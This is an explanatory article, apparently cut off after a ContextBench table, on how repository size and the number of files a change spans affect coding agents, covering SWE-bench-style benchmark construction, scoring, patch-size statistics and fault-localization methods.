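# How repository size and the spread of a change affect coding agents

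## Repositories, patches and how coding agents are tested

Coding agents are programs that use a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to change software. A person gives the agent a project and a description of a bug or a missing feature. The agent finds the relevant code, edits it and returns the result. The project may contain thousands of files when the agent needs only one, or the change may involve dozens of files whose edits must all be correct and work together. Researchers mostly test agents on collections of real bugs from open-source projects. The size of the project and the number of files changed both affect the scores, for different reasons.

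### A small bug and its fix

Suppose a town library runs its lending desk on a small program of twelve files. The files are stored in a repository. GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source projects, compares a repository to a project folder that also keeps the revision history of every file. Each entry in that history is a commit, a saved change with its own identifier. Anyone with a copy of the repository can restore the whole project to its state at a given commit.

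A library member opens an issue, GitHub's word for a report, request or question about a project, titled "Late fee on the due date". The member returned a book on the day it was due but still had to pay a late fee, and had received an overdue notice by email that morning. Both problems come from the same mistake in two files. `fees.py` charges the fee if the return date is on or after the due date, when it should charge only if the return date is after it. `notices.py`, which sends the emails, has its own copy of the comparison with the same mistake.

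A developer corrects both files and submits the correction as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers review and then either merge into the repository or turn down. The substance of a pull request is a patch, the set of line edits that turns one version of the repository into another. Without its tests, this one looks as follows:

```
--- a/fees.py
+++ b/fees.py
@@ -12,3 +12,3 @@
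 def late_fee(loan, returned):
-    if returned >= loan.due:
+    if returned > loan.due:
         return LATE_FEE
--- a/notices.py
+++ b/notices.py
@@ -30,3 +30,3 @@
     for loan in loans:
-        if today >= loan.due:
+        if today > loan.due:
             email_overdue(loan)
```

Lines with a minus sign are removed, lines with a plus sign are added, and unmarked lines are context that shows where the edit belongs. A hunk is one contiguous block of edited lines, which the manual for GNU diff, a standard tool for comparing files, describes as a group of differing lines between stretches that the two versions share. This patch has two hunks, one per file, each under a line of @ signs and line numbers. It edits four lines, by the usual count of lines removed plus lines added.

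The developer also writes two tests. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program and checks the result, and a project's test suite is all of its tests together. One new test returns a book on its due date and checks that there is no fee. The other runs the code that sends the morning's emails on the due date and checks that no overdue notice goes out. The suite's 40 existing tests had all passed despite the bug because none of them covered the due date itself.

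### What the agent does

*Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of the adoption of coding agents by GitHub projects, defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, has access to tools and works toward a goal. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file. The program around it, called the scaffold, sends it the task and a list of tools, runs whichever tool it requests, puts the output into the next message, and repeats until the model reports that the job is finished or a limit is reached. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, compared the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds and found very different designs, with zero to 37 tools for the model to call. But every scaffold that lets the model work on its own gives it some way to read, search, edit and run code.

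The loop can be tiny. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, describes a teaching agent, Ark, whose central loop takes 18 lines of Python. Ark's model can list the files in a directory, read a file, find a piece of text, run the tests, or finish by handing over a patch. On the library bug, an agent of this sort might go through these steps:

1. The scaffold sends the model the issue and its instructions. The model requests a list of files and gets twelve names.
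2. It searches for "late fee" and gets a line in `fees.py`.
3. It reads `fees.py` and picks out the faulty comparison.
4. It searches for other places that use `loan.due`, finds `notices.py`, and reads that too.
5. It corrects both files and runs the 40 tests. All pass.
6. It submits the patch.

An agent can skip the second search in step 4 without any warning. The issue's title is about the fee, the first search leads to a plausible cause, and the 40 tests pass whether the agent corrects one file or both.

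One of the ten tasks that Valente gave Ark was to rename a function in a small shop program. Ark renamed the function and updated the visible test, but missed other places that used the old name. Although the visible tests passed, the hidden check crashed because one module still tried to import the function by its old name. Ark ran each task once, with a single model, so the case shows how such a failure can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

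The model retains nothing between requests, so the scaffold has to resend whatever the model still needs. This text has to fit in the model's context window, which is the limit on how much it can take in at once. Ark resends the four most recent steps and a summary of which files the model has read and which searches it has made. This causes no difficulty in a repository of twelve files, but in one with several thousand, the agent works from the small part that it happened to open.

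### How a benchmark scores the patch

An issue-resolution benchmark turns episodes like the library's into exam questions. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, set the pattern. They start from a merged pull request that resolved an issue and changed some test files, and they split it in two. The edits to test files become the test patch. The rest is the gold patch, the human developers' own change, which they keep as the reference solution. Then they rewind the repository to the commit that the pull request started from, add the new tests, and run them once without the gold patch and once with it. Comparing the two runs gives two lists:

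- Fail-to-pass tests fail without the gold patch and pass with it. In the library's case these are the two new tests.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both times. These are the 40 old ones, and they guard against a fix that breaks something else.

The agent gets the issue and the rewound repository but does not see the tests that will decide its score. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announced a hand-checked selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks, also states this. Once the agent has submitted its patch, the evaluator takes a clean copy of the old repository, adds the test patch, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. If the agent's patch does not apply, even after an automatic attempt to repair its line numbers and context, the score is zero.

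An agent's patch scores 1 if it applies and all the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass, and 0 otherwise. The resolve rate is the share of tasks that score 1. The patch doesn't have to resemble the gold patch, because only the tests count. *Switch-SWE* (November 2026), a benchmark in which agents move back and forth between unfinished tasks, still uses this rule and treats a timeout as a failure.

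The table below shows what it does to four possible patches for the library bug. The last column gives the names Jimenez and colleagues use for these outcomes when they analyze results in more detail than the resolve rate.

| Patch | Fail-to-pass | Pass-to-pass | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects both files | 2 of 2 | 40 of 40 | 1 | Resolved |
| Corrects `fees.py` only | 1 of 2 | 40 of 40 | 0 | Partially resolved |
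| Corrects both, breaks another function | 2 of 2 | 39 of 40 | 0 | Breaking resolved |
| Edits a comment, corrects nothing | 0 of 2 | 40 of 40 | 0 | No-op |

The agent that found one of the two files did half the work but scores zero, the same as the agent that did none. Some researchers also report a score that gives partial credit. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) records the fraction of fail-to-pass tests that a patch repairs, so a patch that repairs seven of ten gets 0.70, although the task still counts as unresolved. On this measure, the half-fix of the library bug would get 0.50.

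Near misses can make up a large share of failures. *Zero2Repo* (2026) has agents write entire repositories from scratch instead of fixing an issue, but as with issue fixing, a submission must pass every test to be accepted. Of 121 failed submissions, 95 passed at least 90% of the hidden tests. On one task, a submission can pass 387 of 388 tests and still fail.

All this affects wide changes more. Suppose an agent gets each necessary edit right 95% of the time, independently of the others, and the tests cover every edit. It then completes a fix in one place 95% of the time, in two places 90%, in ten places 60% and in fifty places 8%. Real edits are not independent, since an agent that has understood the problem will probably get most of them right, and one that has misread it may get none. Still, unless the edits always all succeed or all fail, the resolve rate drops as their number grows,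 even if the agent is just as good at each one. Some of the drop on wide changes therefore comes from the number of edits alone, whether or not the changes are harder to understand.

The strictness is defensible, because a library that merged the half-fix would stop charging the fee but still send the wrong email, and someone would have to find the other file anyway. The tests are the weaker point. If the developer had written a test for the fee but none for the email, the half-fix would have counted as resolved. Tests can also fail a correct patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or the problem description of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function by a name that the issue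 never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

### Two different sizes

Repository size is the number of files and lines of code in the repository before the change. Change scope is the number of files, hunks and lines the change edits. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as separate axes of difficulty, one belonging to the project and the other to the fix. The library bug is small on both, but cases that are large on one and small on the other are easy to find.

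Django, a widely used framework for building websites, is a big repository. Jimenez and colleagues count an average of about 6,400 files and 407,000 lines across the SWE-bench tasks that come from it. In one of those tasks, Django checks usernames against a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python also accepts a name with a line break at the end. The fix is to replace `$` with `\Z`. Two neighbouring classes in the same file use the pattern, so the gold patch, which OpenAI reprints, makes the same one-line correction twice. Very little work remains once the agent has opened that file, so any difficulty is in finding it.

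For the opposite case, suppose that some years later the library program has 66 files and about 17,000 lines, the size Zhang and colleagues list for Starlette, a compact web toolkit. The maintainers decide that a loan should record the hour it falls due as well as the day, and fifty of the files use that field. A text search for `loan.due` lists nearly all of them in a second, but the fifty edits have to agree with one another. If 49 files use the new format and one still uses the old, a test that reaches that file will fail, and the task scores zero.

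Many real tasks involve both a large repository and a change that spans many files, so nobody can tell from a failed run alone which of the two caused the failure. To separate the two effects, we first need to know how large changes are, both in the benchmarks and in the pull requests that developers merge. The remaining questions are how agents find the code to change (fault localization), how their success rate changes as the repository grows, how many more tasks they would resolve if they were told which files to edit, and why they still fail when they have the right files but the change spans many of them.

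## How large changes are in benchmarks and in real pull requests

Most tasks in the best-known issue-resolution benchmarks require editing one file in a repository of a thousand or more files. Many real pull requests are small too, but a minority change dozens of files, and researchers filter out most of these when they collect benchmark tasks.

### Patch sizes in the benchmarks

SWE-bench takes its 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. Jimenez and colleagues report that in the median task, the repository has just under 1,900 files and about 400,000 lines, and the gold patch edits about 15 lines in a single function. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-bench Multimodal*, later found that 83% of the tasks edit one file. The rest include the gold patch that edits the most files, 31, and the one that edits the most lines, 5,888.

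Patches in the hand-checked SWE-bench Verified are even smaller. They average 14.3 lines in 2.4 hunks, according to Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Skywork-SWE*, and 1.25 files, according to *SWE-Proof* (2026). Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* that 85.8% of the patches change only one file.

Setting up old versions of a project so that their tests run takes a lot of manual work, which is why SWE-bench stopped at a dozen projects. Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev (2025) automated this work in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* and built two benchmarks. SWA-Bench has 535 tasks from 44 applications, which are programs that people run rather than libraries that other programs build on. SWEE-Bench has 885 tasks from 366 less popular projects.

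The table also includes SWE-bench Multimodal, whose tasks come from JavaScript projects with a visual component, and Skywork-SWE, 10,169 Python tasks that Zeng and colleagues collected to train a model. In cells with two numbers, the first is the mean and the second is the median. Test files are excluded from all patch figures.

| Benchmark | Files in repository | Lines in repository | Files edited | Hunks | Lines edited | Tasks editing one file |
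|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 3,010 / 1,900 | 438,000 / 400,000 | 1.7 / 1 | – | 32.8 / 15 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | same 12 projects | same 12 projects | 1.25 / 1 | 2.4 (mean) | 14.3 (mean) | 86% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 1,799 (median) | 549,000 (median) | 2 (median) | – | 27 (median) | 40% |
| Skywork-SWE | – | – | 2.5 (mean) | 6.0 (mean) | 74.2 (mean) | 42% |
| SWA-Bench | 899 (mean) | 112,000 (mean) | 3.26 (mean) | – | 104.3 (mean) | – |
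| SWEE-Bench | 77 (mean) | 14,800 (mean) | 3.26 (mean) | – | 169.9 (mean) | – |

Repository sizes can be safely compared only within one source, because researchers do not agree on which lines to count. For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues report a mean of 438,000 lines and Vergopoulos and colleagues a mean of 321,000. Yang and colleagues report a median of 734,000, nearly twice the median in the table. Lin and colleagues report a mean of 120,000 for SWE-bench Verified, although its tasks come from the same 12 projects. The counts of edited files agree much better (1.7 and 1.66 for SWE-bench).

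SWE-bench Verified leaves out many of the largest changes in the full SWE-bench. In the full benchmark, the mean patch is about twice as long as the median because a few very long patches pull the mean up. In Verified, even the mean is below 15 lines. Verified's multi-file tasks also involve fewer files. Tasks in the full benchmark edit 1.7 files on average, and 83% edit only one. Out of every 100 tasks, the 17 that edit several files therefore account for 87 of the 170 file edits, or about five each. By the same calculation, multi-file tasks in Verified average fewer than three.

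The hand check may be the reason. According to *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), engineers filtered out tasks whose issue left too much unspecified or whose tests were too restrictive. A wide change takes more words to specify and usually comes with more tests, any of which can be too restrictive, so it had more ways to fail the check.

### What each collection step removes

Jimenez and colleagues started from 93,139 pull requests and kept 2.5% of them. The later collections follow nearly the same steps. The table shows how many pull requests were left after each step.

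| Collection | Merged, with an issue and changed tests | Environment builds | At least one test flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 11,407 | – | 2,294 |
| Skywork-SWE | 146,568 | 23,389 | 10,169 |
| SWEE-Bench | 2,115 | 1,513 | 885 |
| SWA-Bench | 1,527 | 893 | 535 |

The pull request must have **a linked issue**, shown by a phrase such as "fixes #24" in its title, description or commit messages. This excludes work that maintainers do without a filed issue, such as updating dependencies, reorganizing a directory, or adding a feature they agreed on in a chat. Some of these changes are tiny, and some are among the widest a project makes.

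**Requiring a change to the tests** drops most edits to documentation and build settings, and small corrections made without a test. In the library project, a pull request that corrects a spelling mistake in the overdue email would be excluded. The condition therefore removes many of the smallest changes as well as some of the largest. It also means that every remaining pull request changed at least two files, one with tests and one without. SWE-bench removed 88% of its candidates by requiring a test change, a linked issue and a merge by the maintainers. Newer collections, such as *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which covers many programming languages, still require a linked issue and new or modified tests.

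The evaluator has to build a working environment by installing the project as it stood on the day of the pull request. Zeng and colleagues tried one default recipe, with Python 3.9, on all their candidates and lost 84% of them. Vergopoulos and colleagues used a language model that reads the project's own instructions, tries them and repairs errors. This worked for only 514 of 2,377 repositories for SWEE-Bench and 44 of 154 for SWA-Bench. In three of the five failures they inspected, the only documented way to run the tests was to start Docker containers (packages that hold a program with everything it needs), which their tool could not do. Developers often use containers for systems made of several cooperating programs, where one change may have to modify more than one program, so this step probably excludes some wide changes too.

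Each task must have at least one fail-to-pass test, which fails before the change and passes after it. A refactoring reorganizes code without changing what it does, so it normally passes the same tests before and after and doesn't qualify, however many files it touches.

Jimenez and colleagues also removed tasks whose tests crashed on the old code because the tests used a function or class that the gold patch creates. This keeps agents from failing because they chose a different name, but it also removes many tasks that add features, since new features often come with new functions. Neither Vergopoulos and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues list such a rule among their filters, which may partly explain why the patches in their sets are larger.

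### The same steps on other repositories

The filters alone do not produce patches as small as SWE-bench's. The clearest evidence is a set of 225 tasks that Jimenez and colleagues collected for developers to practise on, from six Python projects outside the 12 used for testing. They followed the same procedure but kept only tasks from 2019 or later. When each project counts equally, the average gold patch edits 2.2 files and 76 lines in the practice projects, compared with 1.7 files and 42 lines in the test projects.

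Patches in SWA-Bench and SWEE-Bench are wider still, with an average of 3.26 files in both sets. That is about double the average for SWE-bench, which Vergopoulos and colleagues measured again alongside their own sets and put at 1.66 files and 41 lines. Patches are narrow in all 12 SWE-bench projects, so the low average is not due to the many tasks from Django, which has short patches. Counting each project once still gives an average of 1.7 files. The widest patches are those of xarray, a library for tables of scientific data, and they average 2.45 files, fewer than in SWA-Bench or SWEE-Bench.

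The types of files a change edits also depend on the programming language. In SWE-bench Multimodal, 28% of the gold patches edit more than one type of file, for example a script and the style sheet that controls a page's appearance, whereas all the gold patches in SWE-bench edit only Python files.

But adding repositories does not guarantee larger patches. *SWE-World* (2026) collected 16,550 tasks from 3,763 repositories, more than any set in the tables above, but its average patch edits 1.55 files and 19 lines.

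Larger repositories do not have larger patches either. SWEE-Bench has by far the smallest codebases in the table and the longest patches, while Django has 6,400 files and an average patch of 1.5 files and 18.5 lines. This may be partly because the projects in SWE-bench were older when their issues were filed, and a mature project has less left to restructure. Popular projects also tend to have clear rules for contributors, as Jimenez and colleagues note when they explain their choice of projects, and these rules often include keeping pull requests small. Researchers who want wide changes will not get them just by picking larger repositories.

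### Sizes of real pull requests

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced AIDev, a collection of pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub. These pull requests were not selected for having issues and tests, so they help show how far the benchmarks differ from ordinary work. The collection began with 456,535 agent pull requests and has grown since. For comparison, it includes about 6,600 pull requests by people in popular repositories where the agents were also active.

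*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compares 31,268 closed pull requests by coding agents with 6,135 by people. The median agent pull request changes 3 files and 90 lines, and the median human one changes 4 files and 88 lines. Both look far larger than SWE-bench's one file and 15 lines.

Part of the gap comes from the counting. AIDev counts every file in the pull request, whereas a gold patch leaves out the tests. Vergopoulos and colleagues measured the two parts separately, so we can add them up again:

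| Benchmark | Mean files, gold patch | Mean files, with tests | Mean lines, gold patch | Mean lines, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 1.7 | 3.2 | 41 | 80 |
| SWA-Bench | 3.3 | 5.2 | 104 | 179 |
| SWEE-Bench | 3.3 | 5.3 | 170 | 261 |

A "single-file" task in SWE-bench therefore came from a pull request that changed at least two files. The typical SWE-bench pull request still changes fewer files than the median human pull request, which changes four, but the difference is probably closer to twofold than fourfold.

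Agents' pull requests seem to touch somewhat fewer files than people's, though studies disagree about how much. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, looked only at merged pull requests in AIDev and found a medium-sized difference, with a Cliff's delta of 0.45. This means that when every human pull request is paired with every agent one, the share of pairs in which the human's touches more files is 45 percentage points higher than the share in which the agent's does. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found fewer files in agents' pull requests in every quarter it examined, but with negligible effect sizes. Pham and Ghaleb's agent data end in July 2025, so they may understate the size of the pull requests agents submit now.

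Some agent pull requests change far more files than the median. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) counts 177,743 changed code files in 19,881 merged AIDev pull requests, each of which changes at least one code file. The mean is 8.9 code files per pull request, about three times Pham and Ghaleb's median for agents. The two samples differ, since the median also covers unmerged pull requests and files of every kind, but a gap this wide implies that some changes are very large.

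In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a test of automated code review, the distribution of files changed has the same shape on a smaller scale. Its 350 pull requests touch a median of 6 files, a mean of 9.2 and a maximum of 83. The benchmark includes only pull requests that drew substantial comments from reviewers, which probably raises the median, and excludes those with more than about 800 added lines, which shortens the tail.

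All of these projects are on GitHub, but some companies work in much larger repositories. *Code Review at Google* (Söderberg, 2020) describes a single repository with more than a billion files and 35 million commits. The typical change is small even there, in one of the largest repositories in existence. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analyzed the logs of 9 million reviewed changes at Google and found a median size of 24 lines. About 35% of the changes edited a single file and about 90% edited fewer than ten, which leaves about 900,000 changes that each edited ten files or more.

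Counting each reviewed change separately can also make a wide task look like many small ones. Suppose a team replaces a function that 2,000 files use and sends the edits out for review in 200 batches of ten files. The log will contain 200 small changes, although a person giving the job to an agent would describe it as one task.

### Counting changes or counting edits

Most of a project's pull requests can touch a single file even when most of the work is in changes across many files. Suppose a project's last ten pull requests touched 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 9 and 30 files. The median is one file and the mean is five, though none of the ten touched exactly five. Six of the ten, or 60%, are single-file changes, but they account for only 6 of the 50 file edits, or 12%. The largest pull request alone accounts for 60% of the edits.

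The same calculation shows larger differences between the benchmarks than their medians do. Single-file tasks account for about 69% of all file edits in SWE-bench Verified and 49% in SWE-bench, but only 17% in Skywork-SWE. An agent that could only make single-file changes could in principle score 86% on Verified and 42% on Skywork-SWE, while covering only about 17% of the file edits in Skywork-SWE.

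A developer who hands an agent one request at a time cares about the share of requests it can complete, and most requests are small changes. A manager who wants to know how much of a project's editing an agent could take over needs the share of edits instead. That share is only a rough guide to effort, because a tool can rename a function in 30 files in a few seconds, while a one-line fix can take days to find.

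### What the benchmarks under-represent

Repository size is the weakest complaint against SWE-bench, at least by open-source standards. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) measured GitHub repositories that receive pull requests from both agents and people, nearly all of them with at least 100 stars. Their average size is about 845 code files, calculated on a logarithmic scale and weighted by the number of review comments. Farrag calls a repository large if it has more than about 3,000. SWE-bench's median of 1,900 files is well above that average, and SWEE-Bench's mean of 77 is far below it. SWE-bench does lack variety, since over half of its tasks come from two projects. Its largest codebase has 886,000 lines outside the tests, so it offers no evidence about company repositories with many millions of lines.

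Benchmarks and real pull requests differ more seriously in the kinds of task they contain. Jimenez and colleagues counted the labels that maintainers had put on SWE-bench's issues. Most labels don't indicate a kind of task, but among those that do, 481 mark a bug or a regression (something that used to work and no longer does) and 167 mark a feature, a ratio of nearly three to one. Pham and Ghaleb found that 28% of the human pull requests in AIDev were features and 27% were bug fixes. Another 23% were routine upkeep or changes to how the project builds, and few of those would have both a linked issue and a test that goes from failing to passing.

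The absence of feature requests also helps explain why the largest changes are missing. *RealSWE* (2026) draws its tasks from Verified and from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with larger patches. Its feature requests need changes to 5 files and 187 lines on average, while its bug fixes need changes to 3 files and 82 lines. A filter that removes feature requests therefore lowers the average patch size, even if it doesn't select for size.

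Changes to many files are rarest in SWE-bench Verified, where multi-file tasks average fewer than three files. Its scores are good evidence of how well agents fix small, well-described bugs in established Python projects, but weak evidence of how well they handle changes to ten or more files, which make up about a tenth of the reviewed changes at Google. The scores provide almost no evidence about refactorings, which the benchmark excludes at any size because each task needs a test that fails before the change and passes after it.

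## How an agent finds the code to change

An agent that receives an issue and a repository of 2,000 files first has to work out which files to edit. This step, called fault localization, is the same whether the issue reports a bug or asks for a feature. Some systems rank the files with a formula, some take the model through fixed stages, and some let the model search freely. *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (Fattha, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared all three approaches on the same issues, and the model did best when it could search freely.

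### Ranking files by their words

The oldest methods treat the issue as a search query and the repository's files as documents. BM25 (short for "best matching"), a formula that many search engines use, scores each file D against a query Q by adding up a contribution from every query word q:

```
score(D, Q) = sum over q of  IDF(q) × f × (k1 + 1) / (f + k1 × (1 − b + b × L / A))

IDF(q) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))
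```

- f is the number of times the word appears in the file.
- L is the file's length in words, and A is the average length of all the files.
- N is the number of files in the repository, and n is the number that contain the word. IDF, the inverse document frequency, therefore gives rare words more weight.
- k1 and b are settings, often 1.2 and 0.75. The first limits how much repetitions of a word can add, and the second sets how much the formula marks down long files.

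The title of the library issue includes the words "fee" and "due". Suppose that only `fees.py` contains "fee", four times, and that six of the 12 files, including `fees.py` and `notices.py`, contain "due" once each. The IDF is then 2.16 for "fee" and 0.69 for "due". If all the files are equally long, `fees.py` scores about 4.3 on these two words. `notices.py`, which has the same bug, scores 0.69, and so do four files that need no change.

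BM25 scores each file separately, so its ranking doesn't reflect how the files work together. It also does badly when the issue and the code use different words. Reformulate-Retrieve-Localize (RRL) tries to get around this mismatch by having a model turn the issue into better BM25 queries, look at the results and search again. BM25 ranks every file that shares a word with the issue, so someone has to decide how many to keep.

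### Narrowing down in fixed stages

Agentless, a bug-fixing system with a fixed sequence of steps, gives the model the issue and the repository's directory tree, and the model returns a ranked list of up to five files. The model then picks out functions in those files and lines in those functions, and a repair stage writes the patch. The file stage uses only about 4,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) per issue, because the model chooses from the directory tree instead of reading the code.

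The low cost comes with the risk of missing a file. The model could leave `notices.py` off the list because it is not an obvious choice for an issue about a late fee, and the later stages would then not include it. The list also cannot cover a change to more than five files.

### Following calls and imports

LocAgent first turns the repository into a graph whose nodes are directories, files, classes and functions. Lin and colleagues list four relations between nodes: contain, import, call and inherit. The model gets tools for following these links and a BM25 index for finding a place to start. By default, LocAgent searches twice and merges the two ranked lists. CoSIL starts with the directory tree, as Agentless does, but then builds a graph of calls between modules as it searches. It also has the model reconsider its candidates and drop the weak ones.

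A graph helps when the issue describes a symptom in one function and the fault is two calls further down, in code that shares no words with the issue. It is less useful when files depend on each other in ways that the graph leaves out. In the library program, `notices.py` has its own copy of the faulty comparison, so neither file calls the other and the graph may have no short path between them. Lin and colleagues give the example of a timeout in a configuration file that affects three components in different modules, including a database connection and a load balancer. Building the graph also requires a parser for each programming language. LocAgent and CoSIL consider only Python files, so they cannot return a documentation page or a style sheet.

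### Searching, reading and searching again

Many current coding agents, including commercial ones, find code by text search instead of using a graph or an index. The model runs a tool such as grep, which lists every line that contains a given string, then reads some of the matches and searches again until it is ready to edit. Each search can use what the last one found, as when the name `loan.due` in `fees.py` leads the library agent to `notices.py`. Scaffolds often limit how much text each step returns. In SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold, the file viewer shows 100 lines at a time, and a search with more than 50 results returns a request to narrow the query. Its developers found that the 100-line view worked better than a smaller one or the whole file.

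When an agent searches this way, the model has to judge for itself when it has found everything, which it can get wrong. Lin and colleagues saw agents stop at a line that calls a function without going on to the internal function that needed the fix. Repeated runs on the same issue also visited different files and produced different patches. An agent can also spend a lot of time in the wrong part of the repository. Ansible, a tool for automating server administration, had 3,270 files in its test directory in 2020 and 532 in its main source directory, so an agent that starts searching the tests has plenty of plausible but irrelevant code to read.

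### How to score a search

Suppose a fix needs four files and the agent names three, two of which are right.

- Precision is the share of the named files that were needed, here 2/3 or 0.67.
- Recall is the share of the needed files that the agent named, here 2/4 or 0.50.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.57. It is high only if both are high.
- The all-files score is 1 if the agent named every needed file and 0 otherwise, so here it is 0.

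Researchers often score ranked lists by top-k accuracy, the share of issues for which the first k entries contain the answer. The term is ambiguous when a fix needs several files. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) accepts a prediction that matches any needed file, whereas Lin and colleagues require the list to cover all of them. If the agent above put a correct file first, it would succeed at k = 1 under the lenient rule but fail at every k under the strict one.

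The overall score also depends on how results are averaged across issues. If a second issue needs one file and the agent names only that file, the mean of the two F1 scores is 0.79. If we pool the files from both issues, the agent has named three of the five files needed and one that wasn't, so F1 is 0.67. Pooling gives more weight to changes that span many files, and Fattha and colleagues use it for their main results.

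### One model with six kinds of access

Fattha and colleagues used 105 issues that they call multi-file: 57 from Ansible, 22 from Open Library (a web catalogue of books) and 26 from qutebrowser (a web browser). Their main measure counts source files, including documentation but not tests, changelogs or build files. By that measure, 83 of the issues need changes to at least two files and 22 need changes to only one. Each agent worked in a copy of the repository with a single commit, so that it could not look up the fix in the later history.

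The first six rows of the table below show the six configurations, which all use Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. Each row after the first adds something to the one above it. The remaining rows show four published systems running on the same model, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on a larger one.

| What the model gets | Source-file F1 | Issues with every file found (of 105) | Tokens per issue |
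|---|---|---|---|
| The issue only | 0.199 | 13 | 1,000 |
| A Python session for exploring the repository | 0.598 | 46 | 320,000 |
| The same kind of session in a different agent loop | 0.677 | 46 | 650,000 |
| Ready-made tools for searching and reading | 0.695 | 51 | 850,000 |
| A map of the project's subsystems | 0.684 | 48 | 850,000 |
| Specialist agents to consult, one per subsystem | 0.664 | 50 | 1,120,000 |
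| RRL | 0.375 | 26 | 290,000 |
| CoSIL | 0.378 | 32 | 4,000 |
| Agentless | 0.395 | 28 | 4,000 |
| LocAgent | 0.540 | 50 | 1,370,000 |
| Codex with a larger model | 0.751 | 50 | 110,000 |

Most of the gain comes from letting the model explore over many turns. F1 triples when the model can open files, and rises again in an agent loop with a different prompt, a higher turn limit and a standard way of calling tools. Both steps change several things at once, so the experiment cannot show which change matters most.

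The ready-made tools are the only addition Fattha and colleagues tested on its own. They raised F1 by 0.019, which is not statistically significant. Without them, the model wrote its own Python code to list, search and open files, and did about as well.

Dividing the repository among specialists did not help either. The map and the specialists together lowered pooled F1 by 0.031, although the average difference per issue was too small to distinguish from zero. The model consulted a specialist on only about half the issues, so Fattha and colleagues also tried telling it to consult one on every issue. F1 was then 0.676, still below the 0.695 the model scored alone with its tools. Giving the model Agentless's list of files as a starting point made no measurable difference.

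The published systems return ranked lists that may be too long, so Fattha and colleagues also scored just the first few files on each list, choosing the cutoff on other issues. This raised LocAgent's score to 0.586, the highest of the four systems. These systems cannot return the 18% of needed files that are not Python. On Python files alone, LocAgent scores 0.647 with the cutoff and the model with its own tools scores 0.719, so the restriction to Python explains only part of the gap between them. BM25 alone, with a cutoff chosen the same way, scored between 0.31 and 0.50 depending on the project and period.

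Codex had both a larger model and a different agent design, so either could explain its lead. There is separate evidence that the model matters from the plain Python session, where the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.714 and Haiku reached 0.598.

The methods are much closer in how often they find every needed file. LocAgent does so on 50 issues, as many as Codex, despite a much lower F1. Its lists include many unnecessary files, which lowers precision, but omit few needed ones. On the 83 issues that need two or more files, even the best method, the model with ready-made tools, finds them all on only about 32 (38%).

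One reservation is that an AI agent that could read the fix wrote the issue descriptions for 38 of the 105, because many of the newer Ansible pull requests had no usable issue. The order stays the same without those 38, with Codex scoring 0.736, the model with its own tools 0.689 and LocAgent with the cutoff 0.584. The repositories are also ordinary open-source projects, far smaller than the Linux kernel, and maps or limits on output might be more useful in a larger one.

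### Simple search against elaborate search

Lin and colleagues also found that plain text search, used by Codex, did better than a graph, used by LocAgent. On 274 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, Codex ranked the right file first 91% of the time and LocAgent 73%, with the same model and limits. Since one file was enough for Codex in 91% of these tasks, the result is little evidence about changes spread across many files. Codex had a larger lead in finding functions. The first five functions it listed included all the needed ones in 83% of tasks, compared with 60% for LocAgent.

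Lin and colleagues then gave Codex the same structural information in code comments that list what each function calls and what calls it. The share of tasks in which the first five functions covered all the needed ones rose by 2.2 percentage points. Consistency improved more noticeably, with variation between repeated runs falling by about half. In a pilot on 20 tasks, they had offered the agent a tool for looking up calls, but the agent mostly used text search.

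*ContextBench* (2026) measures what agents read as well as what they edit. Experienced developers marked the code needed to solve each of 1,136 issues, which were selected for difficulty from 66 repositories. The marked code averages four files and 460 lines per issue. The table shows how GPT-5 did on 500 of the issues in five scaffolds. The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, offers only ordinary shell commands, while Prometheus searches a graph of the repository.

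| Scaffold | File recall | File precision | File F1 | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 47% |
| SWE-agent | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 49% |
| OpenHands | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 49% |
| Prometheus | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 51% |
| Agentless | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 45% |

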